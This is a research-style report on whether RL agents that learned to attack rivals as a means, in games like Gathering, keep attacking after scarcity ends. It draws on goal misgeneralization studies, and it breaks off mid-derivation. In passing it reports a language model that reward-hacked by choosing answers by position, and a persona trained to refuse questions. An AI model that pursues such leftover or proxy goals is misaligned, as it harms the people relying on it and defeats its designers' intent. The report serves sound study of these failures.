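# Whether AI agents that learned to attack as a means keep attacking once it stops paying

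## How agents learn to attack when only food or survival is rewarded

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment such as a video game. After each action, it receives a new observation and a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into the probabilities of its actions. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a whole run of play. An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore be worth learning if reward tends to follow it.

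Agents that share a world with limited food often learn to attack one another, even though their designers reward only eating or staying alive. Such attacks are instrumental. They earn no reward themselves, but agents learn them because they lead to reward, for example by removing a competitor for food. What happens to the attacks when this reason goes away, because food becomes plentiful or because the agent now does better with the rival around?

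Whether an agent keeps attacking after it no longer earns reward for doing so depends partly on whether training continues. Developers can keep updating the agent's policy in the new conditions, or they can stop training and use the policy as it is, which is called a frozen policy. A frozen policy still reacts to what the agent observes. It may fire when apples are few and hold fire when they are many, but only if earlier training produced that difference. One possible failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

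### The Gathering experiment

The standard example of instrumental attack is Gathering, a two-player game that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents walk around a small grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. The hit itself doesn't change either player's reward, so competition for apples is the only possible reason to use the beam.

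Each agent learned with a deep Q-network. This is a neural network, here a small one, that estimates how much reward will follow from each of eight possible actions, given what the agent can see. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The rest of the time it acts at random: on every step at the start of training, and on one step in ten by the end. After each step, the estimate for the action just taken moves toward

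reward received + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 (0.99 by default) that makes later reward count for less.

An attack gains value through the second term. Early on, an agent fires at random and occasionally hits its rival twice. The hits earn no reward, but the agent then has the apples to itself, and its estimates for that situation rise as it eats. Those higher estimates raise the estimate for the shot that led there, and later the estimates for turning and taking aim.

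Leibo and colleagues varied two things: how long an apple took to grow back, which sets how scarce food is, and how long a tagged player stayed out. After 40 million steps of training they counted how often the agents fired, relative to the time in which both players were in the game. This is close to what "attack rate" will mean from here on, namely how often an agent attacks per unit of time in which an attack is possible. (It is not quite the same, because a beam fired at empty ground counts too.)

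Agents trained with scarce apples or long removals fired often, and more than agents trained with plentiful apples or short removals. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of fire changed with further learning, it almost always rose.

That upward drift occurred while agents learned under fixed rules and constant scarcity, so it doesn't show what happens when scarcity ends. The experiment compared agents that had each learned in their own conditions, though DeepMind's (2017) summary for general readers could suggest that it followed one pair through a change. The summary described agents that coexist peacefully while there are enough apples and learn to tag each other as the number of apples falls. No published study appears to report how often a policy trained under scarcity attacks when it is moved into abundance without further training. Leibo and colleagues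 did match aggressive policies against peaceful ones from other settings, but they did so to compare scores, not how often the agents fired.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents in Gathering. Agents with a longer time horizon (a γ closer to 1) fired more, probably because the benefit of a hit arrives late. Agents with larger networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that peaceful collecting hardly depends on what the rival does, whereas hitting a moving rival takes capacity to learn. Agents with a larger store of past experience to learn from fired less, because the extra practice improved their dodging more than their aim.

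Leibo and colleagues' original work gives some basis for calling the result a habit. They note that deep Q-networks belong to a class of algorithms that researchers treat as a leading model of habit learning in animals, and they limit their conclusions to the part of cooperation that arises from habit rather than deliberation.

### When a hit pays

A small calculation shows why the apple supply matters so much. The numbers are illustrative, except for the 25-step removal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a study that still uses Gathering, has that setting.

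Suppose apples appear at a rate of 0.1 a step and two agents share them equally, so each gets 0.05. Lining up a shot takes 10 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing and so misses 0.5 apples. A hit removes the rival for 25 steps. The attacker can collect up to 0.2 apples a step, so it now gets the full 0.1. That is an extra 0.05 a step, or 1.25 apples over the 25 steps, so the attack gains it 0.75 apples overall.

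If apples instead arrive at 1 per step, half of the supply is more than an agent can pick up, so it collects 0.2 per step with or without the rival. Removing the rival gains it nothing, and it misses 2 apples during the 10 steps it spends aiming. The following results also cover the supply rates between these two.

| Apples arriving per step | Gain from removing the rival | Cost of aiming | Net |
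|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Attacking stops being worthwhile once the supply reaches about 0.29 apples a step, which is still well short of what both agents could eat. Its net benefit is largest at 0.2 apples a step, exactly as much as one agent can eat. When the supply is even lower, an attacker has less to gain and less to lose.

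The same arithmetic fits the other training results. At a supply of 0.2 or below, an attacker loses its own share of apples while aiming and gains its rival's equal share during the removal, so it gains more than it loses whenever the removal lasts longer than the aiming. Longer removals should produce more shooting, and they did. The time horizon matters because the loss comes before the gain. With γ at 0.99 and a supply of 0.1, the discounted gain is about 1.0 apple against a loss of 0.48. With γ at 0.9, the gain shrinks to 0.16 against a loss of 0.33, and the attack is no longer worth learning. At very high abundance, even the far-sighted agents of Leibo and colleagues did not learn to attack, because apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

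The example leaves out a rival that shoots back. In the rich world, an agent that is out of the game for 25 steps misses 5 apples. If the rival is certain to shoot and a first strike would prevent it, the agent gains by giving up 2 apples to aim, even though there is plenty of food for both. When two agents both keep attacking, each can therefore have a reason to continue, so whether attacking still benefits an agent depends on the other player as well as on the apples.

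### Tagging in the Commons Game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), another DeepMind paper, tracked the rise of tagging over time in a larger game. Apples in this game grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back where none are left. A single tag removes an agent for 25 steps and again carries no reward or penalty. The attacker loses only the apples it could have collected while chasing and aiming.

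For roughly the first 900 episodes of training, apples were plentiful, and the agents quickly stopped tagging each other because it brought no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map bare in every episode. From about episode 1,500 they began tagging again, having learned that when apples are very scarce, tagging a rival keeps it away from apples they can take themselves. Over the rest of training, the tagging spread to situations where apples were increasingly plentiful.

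The payoffs suggest that tagging was still useful, even though it looks like a habit that had outlasted its cause. Tagging left fewer agents harvesting, so more apples survived to regrow, and the group's total harvest recovered to slightly above its early level. When Perolat and colleagues compared policies that tag with policies that do not, after 3,000 episodes, those that tag earned more reward whatever the mix of the two. Attacking still brought more reward when apples were plentiful, so abundance is a poor guide to whether an attack has lost its purpose.

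In the early episodes, learning lowered the attack rate when attacks brought the agents nothing. But the attacks that disappeared were random firing by untrained agents, which is presumably easier to remove than a skill built up over millions of steps.

### When survival is the reward

Agents also learn to attack when they are rewarded only for survival. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, put two agents in a room with healing items and a safe zone that slowly shrank to nothing. Each agent earned one point for every step it stayed alive and nothing for a kill, and an episode ended only when both were dead. Killing the other agent brought no clear advantage. After 10 million steps of training, the agents did not seek each other out, but they almost always attacked an opponent that came within reach.

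Fanti also trained agents under a different rule, which ended the episode as soon as only one agent remained and took a point from the dead agent. A kill now stopped the killer from earning more reward, and these agents learned to hold back from attacking. In one version, they swung their weapon constantly while nobody was in range and almost stopped when an opponent came close, which shows that a policy can tie an attack to a very specific situation.

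The evidence is modest. Fanti watched the agents play and described their attacks, but did not report how often they attacked per encounter. The first set of agents may also have had a small reason to attack, such as reducing competition for healing items or protecting themselves from an opponent that would strike first.

In other survival worlds, killing can directly provide food. *Neural MMO* (2019) describes a game in which agents lose food and water every tick and can replace them by foraging or fighting. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, used no reward at all. Their agents live, reproduce and die, and each child inherits a slightly mutated copy of its parent's neural network. The largest runs had more than 60,000 agents at once. A dead agent drops whatever it was carrying, so its killer can eat the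 food it had gathered. Attacking still evolved, and among agents with vision, about three quarters of attacks killed.

Bejjani and colleagues then halved the damage per attack, so that one blow no longer killed a healthy agent. Attacks were much rarer, and the agents spent more of their time moving and eating. As in Gathering, agents attacked less when attacking was less useful. But these populations evolved with the weaker attack from the start, so the experiment again didn't test how agents that had already evolved to attack would respond to a rule change. Evolution also works by replacing individuals, so it is an imperfect guide to what one trained policy will do.

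Some similar games are not evidence of instrumental attack because they also reward attacking directly. In Survivor, a game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), agents received a reward of 5 for eating and 1 for attacking as part of a group. A population of 225 gathered food peacefully, but in a population of 630, agents far from the food started killing others, seemingly because of crowding.

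### How attacking stops paying

An attack can lose its payoff in three ways, and they put different pressure on a policy that is still learning.

Sometimes an attack gains the agent nothing. This was nearly true of Fanti's agents that lived until both were dead, and it is true of an agent that fires when it has no apple to collect. If the attack also loses the agent no reward, training on reward does not discourage it.

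In other cases, attacking reduces the agent's reward. In the rich world, an agent loses 0.2 apples for each step it spends on an attack. An agent that has to hunt down its rival spends 10 steps aiming and loses 2 apples, but one that already has its rival in its sights needs only a step or two to fire and loses almost nothing. If a kill ends the episode, the survivor also loses every point it would still have earned. Designers can also penalize firing the weapon. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses a version of the game Cleanup in which each shot of the penalty beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

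An attack can also remove a partner whose help the attacker needs. In Wolfpack, the companion game to Gathering in the study by Leibo and colleagues, two wolves chase one prey, and a capture earns more reward when both are close by. A wolf that drove the other away would lose the bonus. *SocialJax* (2025) describes Clean Up, a game in which pollution builds up in a river and apples stop growing once it passes a threshold, so everyone's food depends on somebody cleaning the river. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a harder version with hidden rules and found that one cooperative agent in a mixed team could keep the apples growing, but lowered its own score by doing so. An attack that removed that agent would eventually starve the attacker. However, the loss would come long after the attack, and a learning algorithm would have to connect the two despite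 everything that happened in between.

### Measuring what carries over

An agent that still attacks after its setting changes does not show that the habit survived, because an agent trained from the start in the new setting might attack too. In Gathering, for example, the deep Q-networks still act at random on one step in ten by the end of training, and one in eight of those random actions is the beam, so an agent with no use for the beam still fires about once in 80 steps. Fanti's survivors are a stronger example, since they struck at anyone in reach for no clear benefit.

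The right comparison is therefore the native baseline, which is the attack rate of an agent trained from the start in the new setting. From it one can compute a retained share:

retained share = (transferred agent's rate − native baseline) ÷ (rate in the old setting − native baseline)

Suppose an agent that learned under scarcity attacks there at a rate of 0.30, while agents that learned in abundance attack at 0.02. When the first agent is moved into abundance, it attacks at 0.16. Its retained share, the fraction of the original gap that remains after the move, is (0.16 − 0.02) ÷ (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.14 ÷ 0.28, or one half. A value of 0 means that the agent attacks as often as agents that learned in abundance, and a value of 1 means that it attacks as often as it did under scarcity. This measure is defined for this report and is not a standard statistic in the field.

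The ratio means little if agents attack about as often in the old setting as natives do in the new one, because the divisor is then close to zero. The transferred agent and the natives should also face the same kind of opponent, since a rival that shoots first can raise anyone's attack rate. Random exploration has to be equally frequent in all three measurements, or a change in the number of random actions will be mistaken for a change in habit.

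## Why a trained policy can keep attacking after the payoff is gone

A frozen policy will stop attacking when food is plentiful only if training tied its attacks to a shortage of food or to some sign of one, and training under constant scarcity may not create that tie. In the illustrative version of Gathering above, an agent could learn the rule "attack rivals" or the rule "attack rivals when food is short". At a supply of 0.1 apples a step, food is always short, so both rules produce the same attacks and earn the same reward. Rewards therefore can't steer training toward either rule, however long it runs. If the supply then rises to 1 apple a step, an agent following the first rule keeps attacking and collects fewer apples than one following the second, because it misses apples each time it lines up a shot.

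Real scarcity is less uniform than that. Even in a poor world, an agent sometimes has an apple beside it and sometimes has none in view, and it probably learns to eat when it can and attack otherwise. If it then moves to a rich world, where there is nearly always an apple beside it, it might attack far less because it is usually eating, even though it never learned how fast apples grow back. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

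### When reward can't choose between two rules

If two rules earn the same, something other than reward decides which one the agent ends up with. A head start is enough, according to a simple model that Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze. Their policy is a mixture of fixed rules. Rule i is in charge with probability wᵢ and earns an expected reward rᵢ, and training changes only the probabilities. Each rule has a score ηᵢ, its probability is proportional to e^ηᵢ, and gradient ascent on the average reward R moves the score at the rate

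dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

Rules that earn less than the best one fade away. For two rules i and j that both earn the best reward r*, subtracting one rate from the other gives

d/dt log(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R)

The right-hand side is positive whenever rule i is the likelier of the two, so its lead keeps growing.

Suppose a policy starts with three possible rules: "attack regardless" with probability 0.3, "attack only in a shortage" with probability 0.1, and "never attack" with probability 0.6. It then trains in a poor world, where both attacking rules earn 1 and "never attack" earns 0. In the model, by the time "never attack" has fallen to 1%, "attack regardless" has risen to about 95% and "attack only in a shortage" has fallen to about 4%. "Attack regardless" started out three times as likely as "attack only in a shortage" and is now about 24 times as likely, although both earned the same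 reward throughout. If "attack only in a shortage" had started ahead, it would have won in the same way.

There is some reason to expect agents to learn the unconditional rule first. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to pick up goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because they depend on simpler features. "Attack rivals" requires the network to recognize a rival, while the conditional rule also requires it to judge the food supply. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) similarly suggests that gaining resources or control may be simpler for a network to represent than many policies tailored to particular environments. The Gathering results suggest that attacking is itself hard to learn, but an agent that can already attack would still have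 to learn the condition.

A real network doesn't contain a fixed set of separate rules, so a model that assumes one is only a guide. But Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that comes close to fitting that assumption. They trained it on 1,500 transcripts to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had selected a character that refuses them. The researchers created this split on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such splits arise on their own.

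### Misgeneralization and incompetence

An agent can do badly in a new setting because it lacks the skill to act well there, or because it skillfully does the wrong thing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for the second kind of failure. They call a system capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning would make it perform the task well there. They call its behavior consistent with a goal if it already performs that goal well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

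For contrast, they flipped one agent's view of its world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so it was incompetent. In a shooting game, an agent would also be incompetent if it spun on the spot and fired at walls after the map changed. It would be misgeneralizing if it tracked a rival, dodged the rival's beam and walked past a row of apples to get a clear shot, and it could then do more damage because its skills would be intact.

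Langosco and colleagues define the term slightly differently. They ask whether the agent's moves look more like pursuit of some reward or fixed reactions to what is in front of it. If pursuit explains the moves better and the agent still scores badly on the true reward, it has misgeneralized. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition does not formally specify how low the reward must be to count as bad.

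That gap matters for attacks that barely reduce the agent's reward, such as a shot at a rival already in its sights. An agent can keep firing such shots in a rich world and still score close to the maximum. The habit has survived, but the agent's behavior is still consistent with collecting apples, so neither definition clearly applies. A high retained share is therefore evidence of goal misgeneralization only if the agent also gives up reward it could have had.

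In all of this, the reward itself is correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a different problem, in which the reward function wrongly rewards the means, as if a designer had given points for hits because hits lead to apples. A policy trained on a correct reward can still learn to pursue something else that always coincides with it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that learned to choose answers by position after training on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A.

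### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld comes close to the combat question because it contains an action that is useful only while a threat lasts. The world is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. The agent gets 1 point for each apple and nothing for picking up a shield, and it can carry at most 10 shields. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point when it collides with one, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. The agent's input shows the whole grid and the number of shields it holds, which is enough information to follow this policy.

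The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. For each length, they trained ten agents from different random starting points for at least 3 billion steps each. They then dropped the best and the worst and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on those steps does well whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only while monsters are present. In the longer test, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, which left the 25-step agents in a situation they had hardly met in training. They kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on the full 200 steps. Shah and colleagues place their behavior between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are present, with somewhat fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always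 put shields first.

The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random, so they were only stepping on them by accident. If we treat shield collecting as the attack, the 200-step agents would be the native baseline, and the retained share would be about 0 for the 100-step agents and between 0 and 1 for the 25-step agents.

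The researchers wanted an example of this kind from the start and had to adjust the game quite a bit before it appeared cleanly. In an early version, the agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agents. In another, the agents wandered and planned their routes poorly, possibly because the grid was too crowded with objects for planning to help much. Shah and colleagues caution that many of their examples were designed to show the effect and provide little evidence of how common it is. Monster Gridworld shows that an agent can keep a habit after it stops being useful, even when the agent can see that the reason for it is gone, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely this is in a game nobody adjusted.

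The shield case resembles combat in that, after the change, the object of the habit is still present (shields there, rivals in Gathering) but the agent no longer has the original reason to go after it. But shields are defensive. Collecting an extra one only requires a detour, whereas firing an extra shot can start a fight in which shooting becomes useful again. A combat agent that kept attacking might be making a mistake, or it might be responding to hostility that its own attacks had caused.

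### More keys than locks

In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues tested, the shift is a change in quantity, like food becoming plentiful. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This gained it nothing and delayed the reward it was trained to seek. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys drawn in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is already carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe what it had learned as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this partly because picking up keys happens more often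 than opening chests, and so provides more feedback to learn from.

The key example is a closer parallel to combat than the shields. Keys are valuable because they are scarce, much as removing a rival is valuable because apples are scarce, and in both cases the agent could see from the scene that the scarcity has ended. But keys never lose their use entirely. The agent needs one for each chest, so even an agent trained from the start with plenty of keys would pick some up. An attack in a rich world may have no use at all, which should make it easier for training to separate attacks from useful behavior. Rivals also move, dodge and shoot, so chasing one takes more time than a detour to a key, and an attack habit could hurt the agent's performance more than a key habit.

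Langosco and colleagues report that the agent earned much less in the test than in training, but part of that drop may have occurred only because there were fewer chests to open. A fair comparison needs agents trained with many keys, and later work on the same kind of game provides them.

Shah and colleagues found a similar habit in Gopher, a large DeepMind language model, without any change to its weights. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown variables each, in which the computer first asks for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, Gopher responded with "What's 6?" before answering. Such questions had been a means of getting the answer, and the model still produced one when there was nothing to find out.

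### Following a misleading guide

Shah and colleagues tested whether an agent that can see its own reward responds when a habit stops earning reward. They used an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built for a different purpose. It moves through a simulated 3D world and must visit five colored spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and its observations include its past reward. In training, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present and left at a random point. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left.

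In the test, the researchers replaced this guide with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway, received repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have ended with a total of 0 or 1. It could have done better just by leaving the guide after the first penalty and trying the spheres itself.

The falling reward didn't help because reward is just another input to a frozen policy. The agent responds to it only in ways that were useful during training, when the guide was never wrong, so it never learned to leave the guide when penalized. An attacking agent that can see its apple count falling behind would have the same problem. It would need to have learned that a poor score is a reason to stop, from games where attacking sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. An agent that keeps training can recover, as one eventually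 did from a failure it had caused in Tree Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' examples.

This case is stronger than the others because nobody designed the agent to fail and because it involves another player. But the agent learned to follow, which is very different from fighting. Part of the training also directly rewarded the network for predicting where the guide was, which may have made the agent rely on the guide more than it otherwise would. Agents trained for combat have to keep track of their rivals too, but they learn to do so because it helps them land hits.

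### Teaching the condition along with the act

In these games, agents trained only where a habit was useful kept it in places where it no longer helped. The obvious remedy is to train them in both kinds of place. The 100-step agents in Monster Gridworld had met empty grids in training and behaved correctly in them. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, because the coin was always there, and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels largely fixed this. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin always somewhere in the last fifth of the level, and got good results even in tests where it could be anywhere.

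On this view, an agent that attacked in both lean and rich periods of training should learn to "attack when food is short", because only that rule earns the most in both. The argument is convincing, provided that training varies the food supply itself. CoinRun already had a huge range of levels, chosen to make agents robust, but this did not fix the coin problem as long as the coin never moved. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese always lay in an area near the upper right corner, and agents kept treating the corner as the goal until that area was quite large. Varying the maps and opponents in combat training would presumably not help much if food stayed short throughout.

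The condition also has to be visible to the agent. If an agent sees only a small area and apples regrow outside it, a rich world and a poor one can look the same when it decides whether to fire. An agent with no memory then can't learn to tell them apart, no matter how varied its training is.

The Commons Game of Perolat and colleagues is a partial test of whether experiencing abundance teaches agents restraint, since its agents had abundant resources before they learned to tag each other. They came to tag even when resources were abundant, but tagging still increased their reward then, so this was not a failure to learn when attacking is useful. Experiencing abundance teaches restraint only if attacking during it lowers an agent's reward.

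### Choosing training levels by regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how often training must include levels that separate the right goal from a wrong one for an agent to learn the right one. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall clearly short on the right one. For an attack habit, these would be the rich levels.

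Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1 training level in 100 is rich. An agent that attacks regardless scores 0.4 below the best possible in the rich levels and loses nothing in the poor ones, so its average loss is 0.004. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it can produce this agent. In a world where every level is rich, the agent would lose 0.4 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

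Their remedy changes which levels the agent practices on. Regret is the best possible score on a level minus the score the agent gets. An opponent, in the form of a second algorithm, looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. For the agent that attacks regardless, these are the rich levels, so its average loss during training is no longer 0.004 but close to 0.4, and the habit becomes expensive. The researchers prove that a policy which comes within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within 0.01 of the best possible score after any shift among the levels covered. (The guarantee is slightly weaker if the agent can't see everything.)

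The experiments used three maze games. One was a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and some agents trained on none or only on those levels. When training levels were selected at random, agents in Keys and Chests pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. The same was true in a game where cheese usually lay in one corner. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to correct the agents. The 2% that fixed CoinRun therefore seems specific to that game, and a few rich episodes may not be enough to teach an attacking agent to hold back.

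Choosing levels by regret helped at much lower shares in most cases. The most flexible method copied and edited high-regret levels, and when it was given the true best score for each level, it worked in all three games at every share above zero. That score is rarely known, so another version estimated it from the highest score the agent had ever reached on the level. In Keys and Chests, this version did worse than random selection. High scores on levels with few chests are hard to reach by luck, so the agent's poor scores there looked close to the best possible, and the algorithm skipped those levels.

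The same thing could easily happen with an attacking agent. If it always fights in rich levels, it never learns how much it could have eaten without fighting, so its estimated regret there is small. In a game with rivals, the best possible score also depends on what the rivals do. If a rival's shooting makes attacking the best response, an agent that attacks in a rich level would show no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games have a single agent, so their results don't cover games with rivals.

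The method also can't give the agent practice in rich levels if none come up in training and the editing step can't create one. In additional tests, allowing edits that turned ordinary levels into distinguishing ones prevented the failure when the starting share of distinguishing levels was zero. In a food game, a designer who suspects the problem could easily make such an edit by raising the growth rate of the apples. It is harder to know in advance which fixed feature of training will matter later.

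### How much depends on the random seed

Two agents with identical training can learn to pursue different goals when both goals fit that training equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of the first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the choice was between the yellow gem and a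 green line, many of the agents now went for the line and others for the gem, and most got through the maze as well as before.

The cause was how computers store color. Yellow consists of a red and a green signal, so an agent can find a yellow line by watching either one. Training rewards both equally, and the seed seems to determine which one the agent uses. An agent that watches the green signal will go for a green line, which can look like a preference for shape. But this explanation is incomplete. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek predicted each agent's choice in the original test from its choice between a red and a green line, they could account for only a little over half of the variation.

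Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such an agent occurs once in 500 training runs, ten runs would have about a 2% chance of producing one, and a thousand runs about 86%.

As with the color signals, "attack regardless" and "attack in a shortage" can earn the same reward in training. If so, one agent that stops shooting after transfer is weak evidence that another will, even if both attacked at the same rate under scarcity. A test of attack habits should therefore report the retained share for each seed as well as the average. The Monster Gridworld results are less informative on this point because the researchers dropped the best and worst of every ten agents before testing.

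### Goals left over from earlier training

Seeds don't make behavior in new situations arbitrary, however. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen. The choices were largely consistent, and a single score for each object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-back pairings.

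After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to what they had learned to value in the first, even if the second goal had none of the same features. Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and all features gain value equally fast. Training on a red cross then gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. Training next on a black ring gives 0.5 each to black and ring, and leaves the red cross as attractive as it was. If the next goal is a black cross instead, cross already has 0.5, so black and cross each gain only 0.25. Cross ends at 0.75 and black at 0.25. In the model, as in what the researchers observed, an old value that remains useful grows stronger and the new one grows less than it otherwise would.

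The study used one type of network in one type of maze, with a single seed for each training sequence, and its agents had no one to fight. Conditions also favored the survival of the old goals, because the old object was absent from the second stage and the agent never lost reward by pursuing it. When Brown and Young's model includes a second object that earns no reward, training also lowers the value of that object's features, and lowers it more the more often the agent pursues the object. An agent that keeps learning in a rich world is in this position, because its rivals are still there and it gets fewer apples whenever it chases a rival.

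## How fast further training removes an attack habit

An agent that keeps learning can drop an attack habit after a few attacks or only after many thousands of updates, depending on how much attacking now reduces its reward and how the agent learns.

An attack habit fades very differently under value learning than under policy-gradient training. The agents in Gathering learn values, which are estimates of future reward. Fanti trained the survival agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

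### When the agent learns values

Take a single situation with two actions, attacking and eating. Attacking used to be worth 1 and now earns 0. After each attack, the agent moves its estimate Q a tenth of the way toward the reward it received:

Q ← Q + 0.1 × (0 − Q) = 0.9 Q

After n unrewarded attacks, the agent's estimate of an attack's value is 0.9ⁿ. If eating is worth 0.5 and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it switches to eating after 7 attacks, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. This is true whether the agent had attacked a hundred times before or ten million, because the estimate is a single number that doesn't record how long it was accurate.

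If the alternative is worth 0, the agent never has a reason to switch, because its estimate for attacking drops below 0.01 after 44 attacks but never reaches zero. In practice, estimates are noisy enough to hide such a small difference, so the agent may or may not stop attacking, and the reward would be the same either way.

Even a small cost changes this. If each attack loses 0.1 and the alternative is still worth 0, the agent switches after 23 attacks. If each attack loses only 0.01, it switches after 44. (This again assumes that rewards don't vary randomly. If they do, a loss of 0.01 is easy to miss.)

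Real attacks take several steps, which makes the habit slower to unlearn. Suppose an attack consists of aiming and then firing, and the agent can't choose to eat once it has started aiming. The first failed attack lowers the estimate for firing but not the one for aiming, because the agent judges aiming by what it expects from firing, and that expectation hadn't yet fallen when it aimed. With the same learning rate and an alternative worth 0.5, the agent needs 17 attacks to switch. If the attack takes ten steps, it needs about 97. Agents that also learn from a store of past experience, as those in Gathering do, may take longer still, since some of the stored attacks date from when attacking was rewarded.

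The agent also has to learn that eating has become worthwhile. If it hasn't tried eating since the food arrived, its estimate for eating is still 0, and it will keep attacking if it always takes the action with the highest estimate. A single random try raises the estimate for eating to 0.05, and the estimate for attacking falls below 0.05 after 29 attacks. A little random exploration can therefore end the habit in a value learner.

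### When the agent learns probabilities

A policy-gradient agent can be much slower, and its past does matter. Let p be the probability that it attacks, and let a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, set that probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Let c be the cost of attacking, meaning the reward for eating minus the reward for attacking. The average reward is then

J = (reward for eating) − c p

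and since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient that training follows is

dJ/dθ = −c p(1 − p)

The minus sign means that training lowers the attack probability p whenever attacking does worse than eating (c > 0). But this effect is close to zero when p is close to 1. The attack's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the policy's average action in the same situation, is −c(1 − p). If an agent nearly always attacks, its average result is close to the result of attacking, so the advantage is close to zero even if eating would be far better.

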